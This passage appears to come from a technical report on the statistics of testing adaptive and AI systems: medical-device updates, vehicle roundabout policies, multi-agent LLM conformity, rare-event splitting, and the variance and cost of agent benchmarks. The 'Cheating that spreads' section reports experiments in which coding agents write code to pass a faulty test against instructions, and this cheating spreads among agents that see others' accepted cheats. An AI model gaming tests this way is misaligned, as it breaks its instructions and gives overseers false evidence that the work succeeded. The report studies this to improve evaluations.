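The FDA does not rule out models that learn continuously, and the 2024 edition covers updates that software makes automatically. Makers have to state in the plan which changes are automatic, how often they will happen, and whether every device receives the same change or each hospital's device adapts separately. The FDA acknowledges that automatic updates add complexity and suggests that makers limit how far the updates can go. It also asks how makers will monitor performance and whether they can return a device to an earlier version. But it specifies no statistical method for showing that a constantly changing model is still good enough.

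Testing every version soon becomes impractical. If a hundred hospitals each have their own version and it changes monthly, testing each version on 2,800 diseased cases would require 280,000 such cases a month. Few hospitals see 2,800 cases of one disease in a month.

The maker could instead treat the learning procedure as the fixed rule, as Mandrioli and Maggio did with the care service. One run would then be the entire history of a device at one hospital. The tester would need 149 such histories to show with 95% confidence that 98% of hospitals do no worse than the worst one seen. A simulator could generate them, but only if the tester can predict how patients, scanners and medical practice will change over the years.

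Such changes also undermine the approval policies. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated proposals that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them during their good periods. Sensitivity under BAC ended at 0.633, whereas keeping the original version would have given 0.773. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, and looks for policies that can handle shifts.

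Feng, Emerson and Simon found that, even with a stable population, none of their policies could control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that human experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles the updates in between. Generative AI will make such reviews harder to design. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and how to monitor them afterwards.

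## Groups of vehicles and software agents that interact

A tester can restart a self-adaptive program before every run so that one run doesn't affect the next. Restarting doesn't stop systems from affecting each other during a run, as vehicles in a harbour or AI agents working on the same code do. The tester then has to decide how many systems to test together and how much evidence a group provides.

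### Ten vehicles that cannot stop

In *Probabilistic verification of decentralized multi-agent control strategies* (2007), Pallottino, Bicchi and Frazzoli tested a traffic rule called the Generalized Roundabout Policy. It is for vehicles, such as aircraft, that move at constant speed and cannot stop or turn sharply. No central controller directs them, and each has access only to the positions and headings of those nearby.

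Each vehicle reserves a disc just large enough to circle in, plus a safety margin. The vehicle keeps its disc in place by turning right as tightly as it can. Once the vehicle points towards its target, it drives straight and the disc moves with it. If another disc is in the way, the vehicle steers so that its own disc rolls around it, always in the same direction, like a car on a roundabout.

Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues prove in *Decentralized cooperative policy for conflict resolution in multi-vehicle systems* that vehicles following this rule never collide if their discs do not overlap at the start. The proof holds for any number of vehicles because at most six other discs can touch a given disc at once.

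Vehicles that never collide may still fail to reach their targets because they block each other and circle forever. The team proved that this can happen if the targets are too close together. They suspected that it never happens if the targets are far enough apart, but considered a proof "overwhelmingly complex".

Checking every case was also infeasible. With ten vehicles, each run has 60 variables, because every start and every target has two coordinates and a heading. A grid with ten settings per variable would have 10⁶⁰ points, and the number of vehicles, the safety distance and the size of the area can vary too. Pallottino and colleagues therefore fixed those three and sampled the rest. They chose a fairly crowded setting, in which the last vehicle took 80% longer to arrive on average than it would have if the vehicles could ignore each other.

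They drew starts and targets uniformly at random, and discarded any draw with overlapping discs or crowded targets. Because a simulation cannot run forever to establish whether a vehicle is stuck, they counted a run as a failure if any vehicle was still travelling after 4,000 time units. In preliminary runs, extending the limit beyond 1,600 had made little difference.

The sample size came from Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin of 0.01 and 99% confidence,

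n = ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 26,500

They made 27,000 runs, and every vehicle arrived in all of them. They concluded with 99% confidence that the suspected condition is sufficient "to within an approximation of 1%". The runs support a stronger conclusion. By the zero-failure bound, fewer than 0.02% of such random arrangements fail, at the same confidence. A zero-failure test for the 1% bound would have needed only 459 runs.

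Neither figure proves the original conjecture, which covered every arrangement. Vehicles might jam only when they line up almost exactly. Random draws would almost never produce that alignment, but real traffic might, because pilots and harbour masters prefer to line vehicles up.

The team also made more than 20,000 runs that broke the condition on targets or starting positions, and all vehicles arrived in 96.4% of them. They report an overall success rate of more than 99.8% for settings where 5% of arrangements break the condition, but the sum they give, 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.964 × 0.05, comes to 98.9%.

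### Why the size of the group matters

A jam that needs eleven vehicles could not have occurred in any of the 27,000 runs. Doubling the group from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs that can get in each other's way from 45 to 190, and the discs take up twice as much of the same area. The proof against collisions still applies to the larger group, but the evidence about arrival does not. Proofs can also depend on group size. The team notes that earlier rules for aircraft had been proved safe only for two or three aircraft, or for up to five.

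Extrapolating from tests of a few small groups can go wrong, as *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) shows for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In the experiments, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise, and each agent remembers its last few games. After enough games, nearly every group settles on one word.

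Running thousands of language models at once would have been too expensive, so Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then simulated groups from those probabilities. For one pair of words, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 were more likely to pick the first word on their own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. A test with five agents would have wrongly predicted which word larger groups settle on.

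Group size also affected how repeatable the results were. For another pair of words, groups of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same word in 62.6% of simulations at the smallest size shown and in 100% at the largest. Some combinations of model and words always produced the same outcome with only two agents, while for others the outcome still depended on chance with thousands. Two laboratories that tested large groups could therefore get identical results that don't hold for small groups.

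*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compares groups of 20 to 500 agents using three models. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less. Large groups were therefore at least as likely as small ones to adopt a view that their members would not have chosen alone. This suggests that tests on small groups may underestimate this risk, at least for questions of opinion.

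### Counting agents that influence each other

Large groups also make the evidence look stronger than it is. When a robot makes many runs on the same floor plan, the runs resemble each other and count for less. The same happens with agents in one network. Let *N* be the total number of agents, *m* the number in each network and *r* the average correlation between two agents in the same network. Then

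effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For one network of 256 agents with a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 52, so the 256 agents count as about five independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps:

| Agents in one network | Effective sample size, r = 0.01 | Effective sample size, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 72 | 4.9 |
| 4,096 | 98 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 5 |

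A single network can give at most as much information as 1/*r* independent agents. A tester who wants more has to rerun the whole network from a fresh start. Matching the precision of 1,000 independent agents takes about 203 networks of 256 agents each, or 52,000 agents in total. The tester also needs several networks to estimate *r*, because correlation that affects a whole network shows up as differences between networks.

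If the standard concerns the network as a whole, the count is simpler because each network gives one pass or fail, however many agents it contains. Suppose a network fails when more than half of its agents break a rule. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of networks fail, testers must run 299 networks, or about 76,500 agents in total, and see no network fail.

### Cheating that spreads

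In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments to measure how much agents influence each other. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could check its code against a set of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, for example by making the program return the wrong answer the test expected.

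Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, whose agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid also put agents into teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, leaving 191 free to act. Nothing in these networks was labelled as accepted. On one problem, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

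The comparison of 44% with 2% does not by itself prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours, apart from the planted one. Seeing honest neighbours fail the faulty test also led some agents to cheat. The smaller experiments, in which Vaid changed only the contents of the record, provide better evidence of causation.

Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly placed links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. Judging by the agent counts, there were only two networks of each kind. If the agents were independent, the difference of 8 percentage points would be 2.4 standard errors and look convincing. If agents in the same network had a correlation of 0.2, each pair of networks would count as about ten independent agents, and the difference would be only 0.4 standard errors. Vaid acknowledges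 that the design had little power to detect such a difference. The intervals in his charts come from a formula that assumes independent agents, so those for the networks are probably too narrow.

The choice of problem mattered even more. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks was a cheat. Cheating spread on one of only two problems, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often it would spread on programming problems in general.

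### What a test of single agents leaves out

A laboratory that tested 10,000 of these agents one at a time would report a cheating rate of 7%, plus or minus half a percentage point. That figure would be correct and reproducible, but the test would not reveal the 94%, because an agent working alone never sees a teammate's cheat being accepted.

Putting agents into a large team is also not enough to make cheating common. In teams of 256 whose record was still empty, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. Cheating depended on what the record contained, so a standard would have to specify what agents can see as well as how many there are.

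Small details of the test also changed the result. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Team agents who had an empty record and were not told this cheated in 4 of 68. Two laboratories could easily word their instructions differently and not notice that they were running different tests.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents in the team chat deterred cheating better than rejection did, particularly before the system had accepted any cheat. In one experiment without labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

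The effect could also last beyond one task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Tasks given to one agent in a single conversation are therefore not independent runs.

Models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If the cases were independent, its cheating rate under those conditions is below about 3.5% by the zero-failure bound. A network that mixes several models would need its own test.

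Vaid recommends that evaluations of leading models let agents see other agents' graded work. He planted the first cheat in most experiments, so those experiments measure how far cheating spreads once it has begun. Cheating may begin easily with gpt-5.6-luna, since at a rate of 2 in 159, a team of 256 independent agents would have a 96% chance of producing at least one cheat without a planted one.

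### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Other group failures begin much less often, and a tester who waits for one may never see it. Planting the first step, as Vaid did, saves runs but does not measure how likely that step is. *Splitting* estimates both the probability of the first step and the probability that it leads to failure. Variants of the method are also called *sequential Monte Carlo* and *subset simulation*.

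The tester first needs a measure of how close a run is to failure, such as the number of vehicles stuck in a jam, and divides it into levels. Then:

1. The tester starts, say, 1,000 runs and notes the share that reach the first level.
2. The simulator saves the exact state of each successful run at the moment it gets there.
3. The tester draws 1,000 new starting points from these saved states and continues each one with fresh random numbers.
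4. The process repeats until some runs reach the last level, which is failure.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

With six stages of probability 0.1 each, P is one in a million. If each stage has *M* runs and the stages are independent, the relative variance is approximately the sum of the variances of the stages:

(relative error)² ≈ Σ (1 − pₖ) / (pₖM) = 6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054

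Taking the square root gives a relative error of 23% from 6,000 runs. Ordinary Monte Carlo would need 18.5 million runs for the same precision. The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the failure probability adds only one stage. For a failure probability of one in a billion, splitting needs about 13,500 runs to reach a 23% error, while ordinary Monte Carlo needs 18.5 billion.

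The 23% is an ideal figure, because continuations of the same saved state share a past. If 100 of 1,000 runs reach a level, each saved state has about ten continuations. With a correlation of 0.2 between continuations of the same state, the effective sample size is the number of continuations divided by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the relative error rises to roughly 37%. Repeating the whole procedure from the start several times gives a more reliable measure of the error, for the same reason that testers should repeat whole networks.

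Unlike importance sampling, splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities unchanged, so the tester needs no weights. But the simulator must be able to stop, save its full state and continue with new random numbers, which is impossible in a test with real vehicles.

### Splitting applied to a network

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from an overload. In the simulation, data wait in a queue while random stress reduces the network's capacity. The network fails if the delay reaches a critical threshold (100 milliseconds by default) and stays there for five seconds.

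López's measure of closeness to failure uses both the delay and the time spent above the critical delay, because a network that has just crossed that threshold is much further from failing than one that has been above it for four seconds. The measure rises from 0 to 1 as the delay approaches its critical value, and from 1 to 2 as the five-second recovery time runs out. The four levels are a tenth of the critical delay, the full critical delay, and the points at which half and all of the recovery time have passed.

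López limited splitting and ordinary simulation to five million time steps each. Ordinary simulation can complete about 4,167 runs in that many steps, so its smallest possible nonzero estimate of the failure probability is 1/4,167, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting produced estimates several orders of magnitude lower.

The comparison shows that splitting can produce an estimate where ordinary simulation records no events. It cannot confirm the smallest estimates, because ordinary simulation gave no result to check them against. The example is also small for a study of networks, since it models a single queue and no neighbouring equipment that could fail in turn.

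Splitting is most likely to go wrong in how it measures closeness to failure. If a rare power cut takes the network straight from normal operation to failure, there are no intermediate levels, so splitting would almost always miss the failure, just as importance sampling misses a dangerous region the tester overlooked.

The measure is harder to choose for groups. In Vaid's networks, the share of agents who have cheated is an obvious measure, but three cheaters with many neighbours may be more dangerous than ten with few. A poor choice increases the variance of the estimates, so two laboratories using different measures may get different results even though both methods are right on average.

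### When the combinations run into trillions

Testers of military systems often have no single failure to look for. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and teammates among the conditions that may matter, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) likewise concludes that normal testing cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system may have to make a decision.

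In the guidebook's approach, testers start with single components, such as a camera and the program that detects targets in its images, then test combinations of components, whole vehicles and finally teams. At each stage, they run large batches of cheap simulations to find the conditions in which the system's performance is uncertain, then run their few expensive, realistic tests in those conditions. If the realistic results differ from the simulated ones, the testers look for the flaw in the simulation, fix it and run the batch again.

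The simulator's speed determines whether the large batches are practical. The guidebook mentions simulations of trillions of scenarios. A trillion runs would take 10,000 processors about 28 hours if each run took a thousandth of a second, and about 32 years if each took ten seconds.

The Department of Defense requires statistical test design to get more from each test. Testers vary several conditions at once, according to a plan that lets them separate the effects of each, and use earlier results to choose later tests. They deliberately skip conditions in which the system is known to succeed or fail easily. As in the searches for ACAS X failures, the share of failures among the chosen tests is therefore not a failure probability.

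Starting small can miss problems because, as Vaid's experiments show, components may behave well until they interact. The guidebook describes integration testing as "necessary but not sufficient" for detecting everything that may emerge when systems work together, and calls for tests of their interactions at several levels.

It also recommends *runtime assurance*, an onboard monitor that takes over if the system is about to do something unsafe. The evidence required for the main system can then be weaker, as it was at Sizewell B, where a simple system backed up complex software. A monitor on each vehicle may still miss a problem with the group as a whole, such as a roundabout jam in which every vehicle circles at a safe distance from the others.

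### Searching for the edge of good performance

The guidebook recommends a tool from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory for finding doubtful conditions. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) look for *performance boundaries*, places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the result. In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) describes the aim as learning the most about a system from the fewest runs.

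After an initial set of runs, the program fits a smooth surface to the scores using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain the surface is at each untried point. It then picks the next run where the surface is steep and the uncertainty is large. A steep surface suggests a boundary, and choosing uncertain points keeps the program from repeatedly testing the same stretch of that boundary. After the last run, another program groups similar results and picks out neighbouring runs that ended differently.

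Mullins and colleagues tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to reach a goal and get to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, could be anywhere in the area, so their positions gave six variables. Moving an obstacle slightly could turn a successful trip into one that ended with a flat battery.

Mullins and colleagues measured the saving on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. On a function with two variables and sharp edges, their search covered nearly the whole boundary in fewer than half as many runs as a method that spaces its runs evenly. Adding a third variable greatly increased the number of runs needed. They say that their search still beats even spacing as variables are added, but that it cannot stop the number of runs from growing exponentially. The ten vehicles in the roundabout study have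 60 variables, so mapping their boundaries this way looks hopeless unless most of those variables don't matter.

Boundary tests are also hard to fit into a standard that requires two laboratories to get the same result. If a vehicle succeeds with an obstacle in one place and fails with it two metres further east, two crews that position the obstacle slightly differently may report opposite results. If the vehicle acts partly at random, even one crew would need many runs at each position to find where the chance of success drops below an agreed level. The laboratories would do better to compare the positions they found for that drop, and to agree beforehand how many metres apart those positions may be.

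## Scoring language-model agents: repeated runs and their price

A software agent is easier to reset than an underwater vehicle because a tester can copy the files and repeat the instructions word for word, but the agent will often still do something different. It consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its instructions and carries out its commands. Developers compare agents by their scores on a *benchmark*, a set of automatically checked tasks. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), most researchers run each task only once.

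Twelve agent configurations each ran ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. Many papers claim improvements of only two or three points.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

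Small differences grow because each token depends on all the earlier ones. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. The first then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second continued with "Let me check", searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

Tools and websites also add variation. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined agents' logs on three benchmarks and found an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. They also found that some companies replace the model behind a given name without notice, so a second laboratory may unknowingly test a different version.

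In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed 746 failed runs of coding agents and found that 141 had crashed before the agent did anything. A laboratory that counts such runs as failures will report a lower score than one that repeats them.

Many benchmarks also use a language model as a grader, which may score the same work differently if it grades it again. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and found that its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. About 60% of the variance came from whether the agent's work passed formal checks, so the grader was not the main cause. But a grader can also make the same mistake every time, like the oracle in flight-software tests.

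### A thousand answers at temperature zero

The two runs above differed even though temperature zero should make a model deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains why. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

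A server batches requests from several users, and it splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the last digits of a token's probability. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher.

The company gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight.

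Adding the numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement, still about 60% longer than with the ordinary software.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of graphics processors can still significantly change a model's answers, especially if the model reasons at length before answering. Testers who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't control the hardware.

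Identical answers are useful for finding bugs, but like a shared random seed, they reproduce only one of the many possible runs.

Temperature zero can also change the system under test. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation. If a model gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, it will always get it right at temperature zero. If it gets the question right 40% of the time, it will always get it wrong. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

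### These tasks, or tasks like them

Suppose each task has its own success probability for a given agent. Let V_task be the variance of these probabilities between tasks, and V_run the average variance between runs of the same task. Miller shows that with *n* independent tasks and *K* runs of each,

variance of the average = (V_task + V_run / K) / n

For pass-or-fail tasks, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), so with one run on each of n tasks, the standard error is the usual √(p(1 − p)/n). An agent that passes 70% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.21/500), or 2.05 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of 70%.

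More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose V_task is 0.15 and V_run is 0.06. Repeated passes over the same 500 tasks would then have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is what Bjarnason and colleagues measured for the coding model Devstral-2 with one scaffold. The precision depends on what the tester wants to claim:

| Claim about the agent's average | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
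|---|---|---|
| On these 500 tasks | ± 2.1 points | ± 0.7 points |
| On all tasks of this kind | ± 4.0 points | ± 3.5 points |

Spending ten times as much on repeated runs makes the estimate of an agent's score on a fixed task list much more precise, but it hardly improves the estimate of how the agent would perform on other tasks. The US standards institute NIST calls this broader performance "generalized accuracy" in its report AI 800-3. Two laboratories that share a task list can therefore agree closely on a score that is a weaker guide to performance on other tasks than its precision suggests.

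Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent gives an interval that fits neither claim. Desai and colleagues calculated their error bars this way, from five runs of each of 20 tasks per agent. For an agent that succeeds in 30% of runs, this gives a standard error of 4.6 points. With the variances above, the correct standard error would be 2.4 points for those 20 tasks and 9 points for similar tasks in general.

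Related questions cause the same problem. The reading test DROP has about 9,600 questions on 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

### Telling two models apart

Now suppose a tester wants to detect a difference of 2 points between two models that each pass about 70% of tasks. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If each model gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per model is

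n = (1.96 + 0.842)² · (0.21 + 0.21) / 0.02² ≈ 8,200

This is over 16 times the size of SWE-bench Verified. Giving both models the same tasks is cheaper, just as it was cheaper to test two versions of a medical program on the same scans. Miller's formula for paired tasks is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² · (V_diff + V_run,A / K + V_run,B / K) / d²

where *d* is the difference to detect and V_diff is how much the gap between the models' success probabilities varies from task to task. If those probabilities have a correlation of 0.8, V_diff is 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.06. The requirement falls by more than half:

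| Design | Tasks | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, one run each | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| Same tasks, one run each | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Same tasks, four runs each | 1,800 | 7,100 |
| Same tasks, ten runs each | 1,400 | 14,100 |

(Miller's own example calls for 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. It contains an arithmetic slip: the stated correlation of 0.5 halves the variance instead of cutting it by a third, so about 730 questions are enough.)

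Running agents on new tasks is a better use of runs than repeating old ones, but the new tasks have to be written. With 500 tasks, even unlimited repeats could not reliably detect a difference in general performance smaller than about 3.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine passes per agent to detect a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 36 passes for a 1-point gain. Those pass counts are correct for comparing agents on those tasks, but they do not establish that the better agent would also score higher on a different set.

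### Success on every attempt

An average hides how reliable an agent is on any one task. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

*Pass^k* is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, and *pass@k* is the probability that at least one does. A programmer who can check the result and try again may care more about pass@k, but an airline whose agent changes passengers' bookings needs a high pass^k.

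If an agent's average success rate is 90%, its pass^8 can be no lower than 43%. If the agent always solved nine tasks in ten and never solved the tenth, pass^8 would be 90%. Real agents fall in between. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on average and 49.1% on all five attempts. If it had had the same 63.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 10% on all five. Multiplying the average by itself can therefore badly underestimate repeated success, so testers have to measure it directly.

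That takes at least *k* runs of every task. If *c* of *m* runs of a task succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *c*. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 20%, because the single failure has to be one of the two runs left out. With ten successes it is 100%. These estimates are right on average, but a single task's estimate jumps around so much that only the average over many tasks is useful.

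Recent agents' results still vary a good deal from run to run. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), counting the best of three attempts raised the pass rates of an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro by 15 to 19 points. Of the 32 test points in *AgentLens*, 15 passed in all five runs, one failed in all five and 16 had mixed results. On an expense-claims task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), models from the Opus and Qwen families both had a best score of 0.80 over three runs, but Qwen did not reach it consistently.

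### What a test costs now

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run. One evaluation cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites. They did not run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The scaffold also affects the cost. On the same benchmark, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, although their scores were two points apart.

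Longer tasks cost far more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate analysis or inferring how a program works from its output. A run cost $48 on average, about 26 times as much as in Kapoor and colleagues' study. The last column below shows the cost of 3,500 such tasks, the number needed to detect a 2-point difference in the paired example above.

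| Model | Tasks solved, of 77 | Cost per task | One pass | 3,500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $397 | $30,581 | $1.4 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | $68 | $5,200 | $237,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $32 | $2,500 | $112,000 |
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | $3.71 | $285 | $13,000 |

These estimates use list prices and ignore the discounts companies give for text their servers have already processed, so real bills may be lower.

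Each model attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra's score of 48% has an interval of about ±11 points if the tasks are treated as a sample of similar tasks. Its 6.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less than one standard error if the tasks are treated as unpaired, and would be only slightly more than one if pairing reduced the error as much as in the example. Running GPT-6 Astra through all the tasks nine times would cost $275,000.

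Other researchers face the same choice between breadth and repeats. Desai and colleagues ran each task five times, and report that a single run can cost hundreds of dollars and a full set tens of thousands. They recommend their benchmark for occasional tests of leading models, not for everyday development. *Mid-Harness* (2026) stopped at three runs per task because of the cost. *AgentTime* (2026), which tested whether three agents could work for a requested length of time, cost about $93,000 even though almost every condition had only one run.

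The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so two laboratories running the same test at different times could report very different costs. The toolkit in *AstaBench* (2025) calculates every cost from one frozen price list to keep comparisons fair.

### Ways to spend less

A tester who only wants to rank models can drop tasks that every model passes or every model fails. None of the 15 models solved 24 of Li and colleagues' 77 tasks. If those 24 cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's other failures, which averaged $664 each, dropping them would have cut the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra by about half without changing how many tasks any model solved. But the next model might solve some of the dropped tasks, and the pass rate on the remaining tasks differs from the pass rate on the full set.

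Choosing tasks by past results also assumes that new agents will find the same tasks hard. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studied this approach using data from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, where each benchmark had only 13 to 38 agents and two scaffolds. The paper acknowledges that these small numbers limit how reliable any selection can be.

Stopping early saves money on runs that would fail. In Li and colleagues' tests, between 83% and 99% of each model's cost went on tasks it never solved. The third hour accounted for 51% of all spending, because the agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. A one-hour limit would have removed 82% of the cost, but also 42% of the successes, and it would have moved Hunyuan hy4, which is slow at each step, from fourth place to ninth. A shorter limit therefore changes what the test measures and favours fast models.

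*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a more selective rule, in which a program trained on earlier runs predicts whether an agent is about to succeed or fail and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. The paper reports that this saves many steps and tokens while barely changing success rates and rankings. The method assumes that a new agent's runs resemble the earlier ones, which may not hold for an agent that struggles for two hours and then recovers. A tester could check this by letting a random sample of the stopped runs continue to the end.

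Five runs per task are too few to identify the unstable tasks, so evaluators can't reliably repeat only those. A task that passes all five runs could still fail up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence.

A better analysis can get more information from runs that the tester has already paid for. In AI 800-3, NIST uses *generalised linear mixed models*, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model from all the results together. NIST reports that this method, applied to 22 language models on three benchmarks, often quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The extra precision comes from assumptions about how difficulty and ability combine, so a tester should check that those assumptions fit the data.

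### What evaluators are asked to report

Miller suggests reporting every score with its standard error, the number of questions and, if the questions are related, the number of groups. When two models are compared, he also suggests reporting the paired difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting average success over several runs, together with pass@k and pass^k.

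Official guidance is moving in this direction but is still voluntary or unfinished. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on how reliable agents are.

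*Best Practice* (July 2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It complements NIST's draft and refers readers to that draft for more detail on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks. The network asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test in their report and to document what each benchmark is supposed to measure. If they change the instructions or the grading during the work, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

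The network recommends choosing the number of tasks and runs with a power analysis, the kind of calculation that gave 8,200 tasks above. It also tells evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget, but sets no minimum precision for relying on a result. An evaluator who can pay for only one pass over 77 tasks could follow this advice and still report a score uncertain by 11 points either way.

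The document excludes tests of agents, which it says raise further questions about reliability and scaffolds, and refers readers to other guidance on them. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. The network still considers it an open research question whether a cheaper version of an evaluation can count as good practice.

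## Rare harmful outputs of language models

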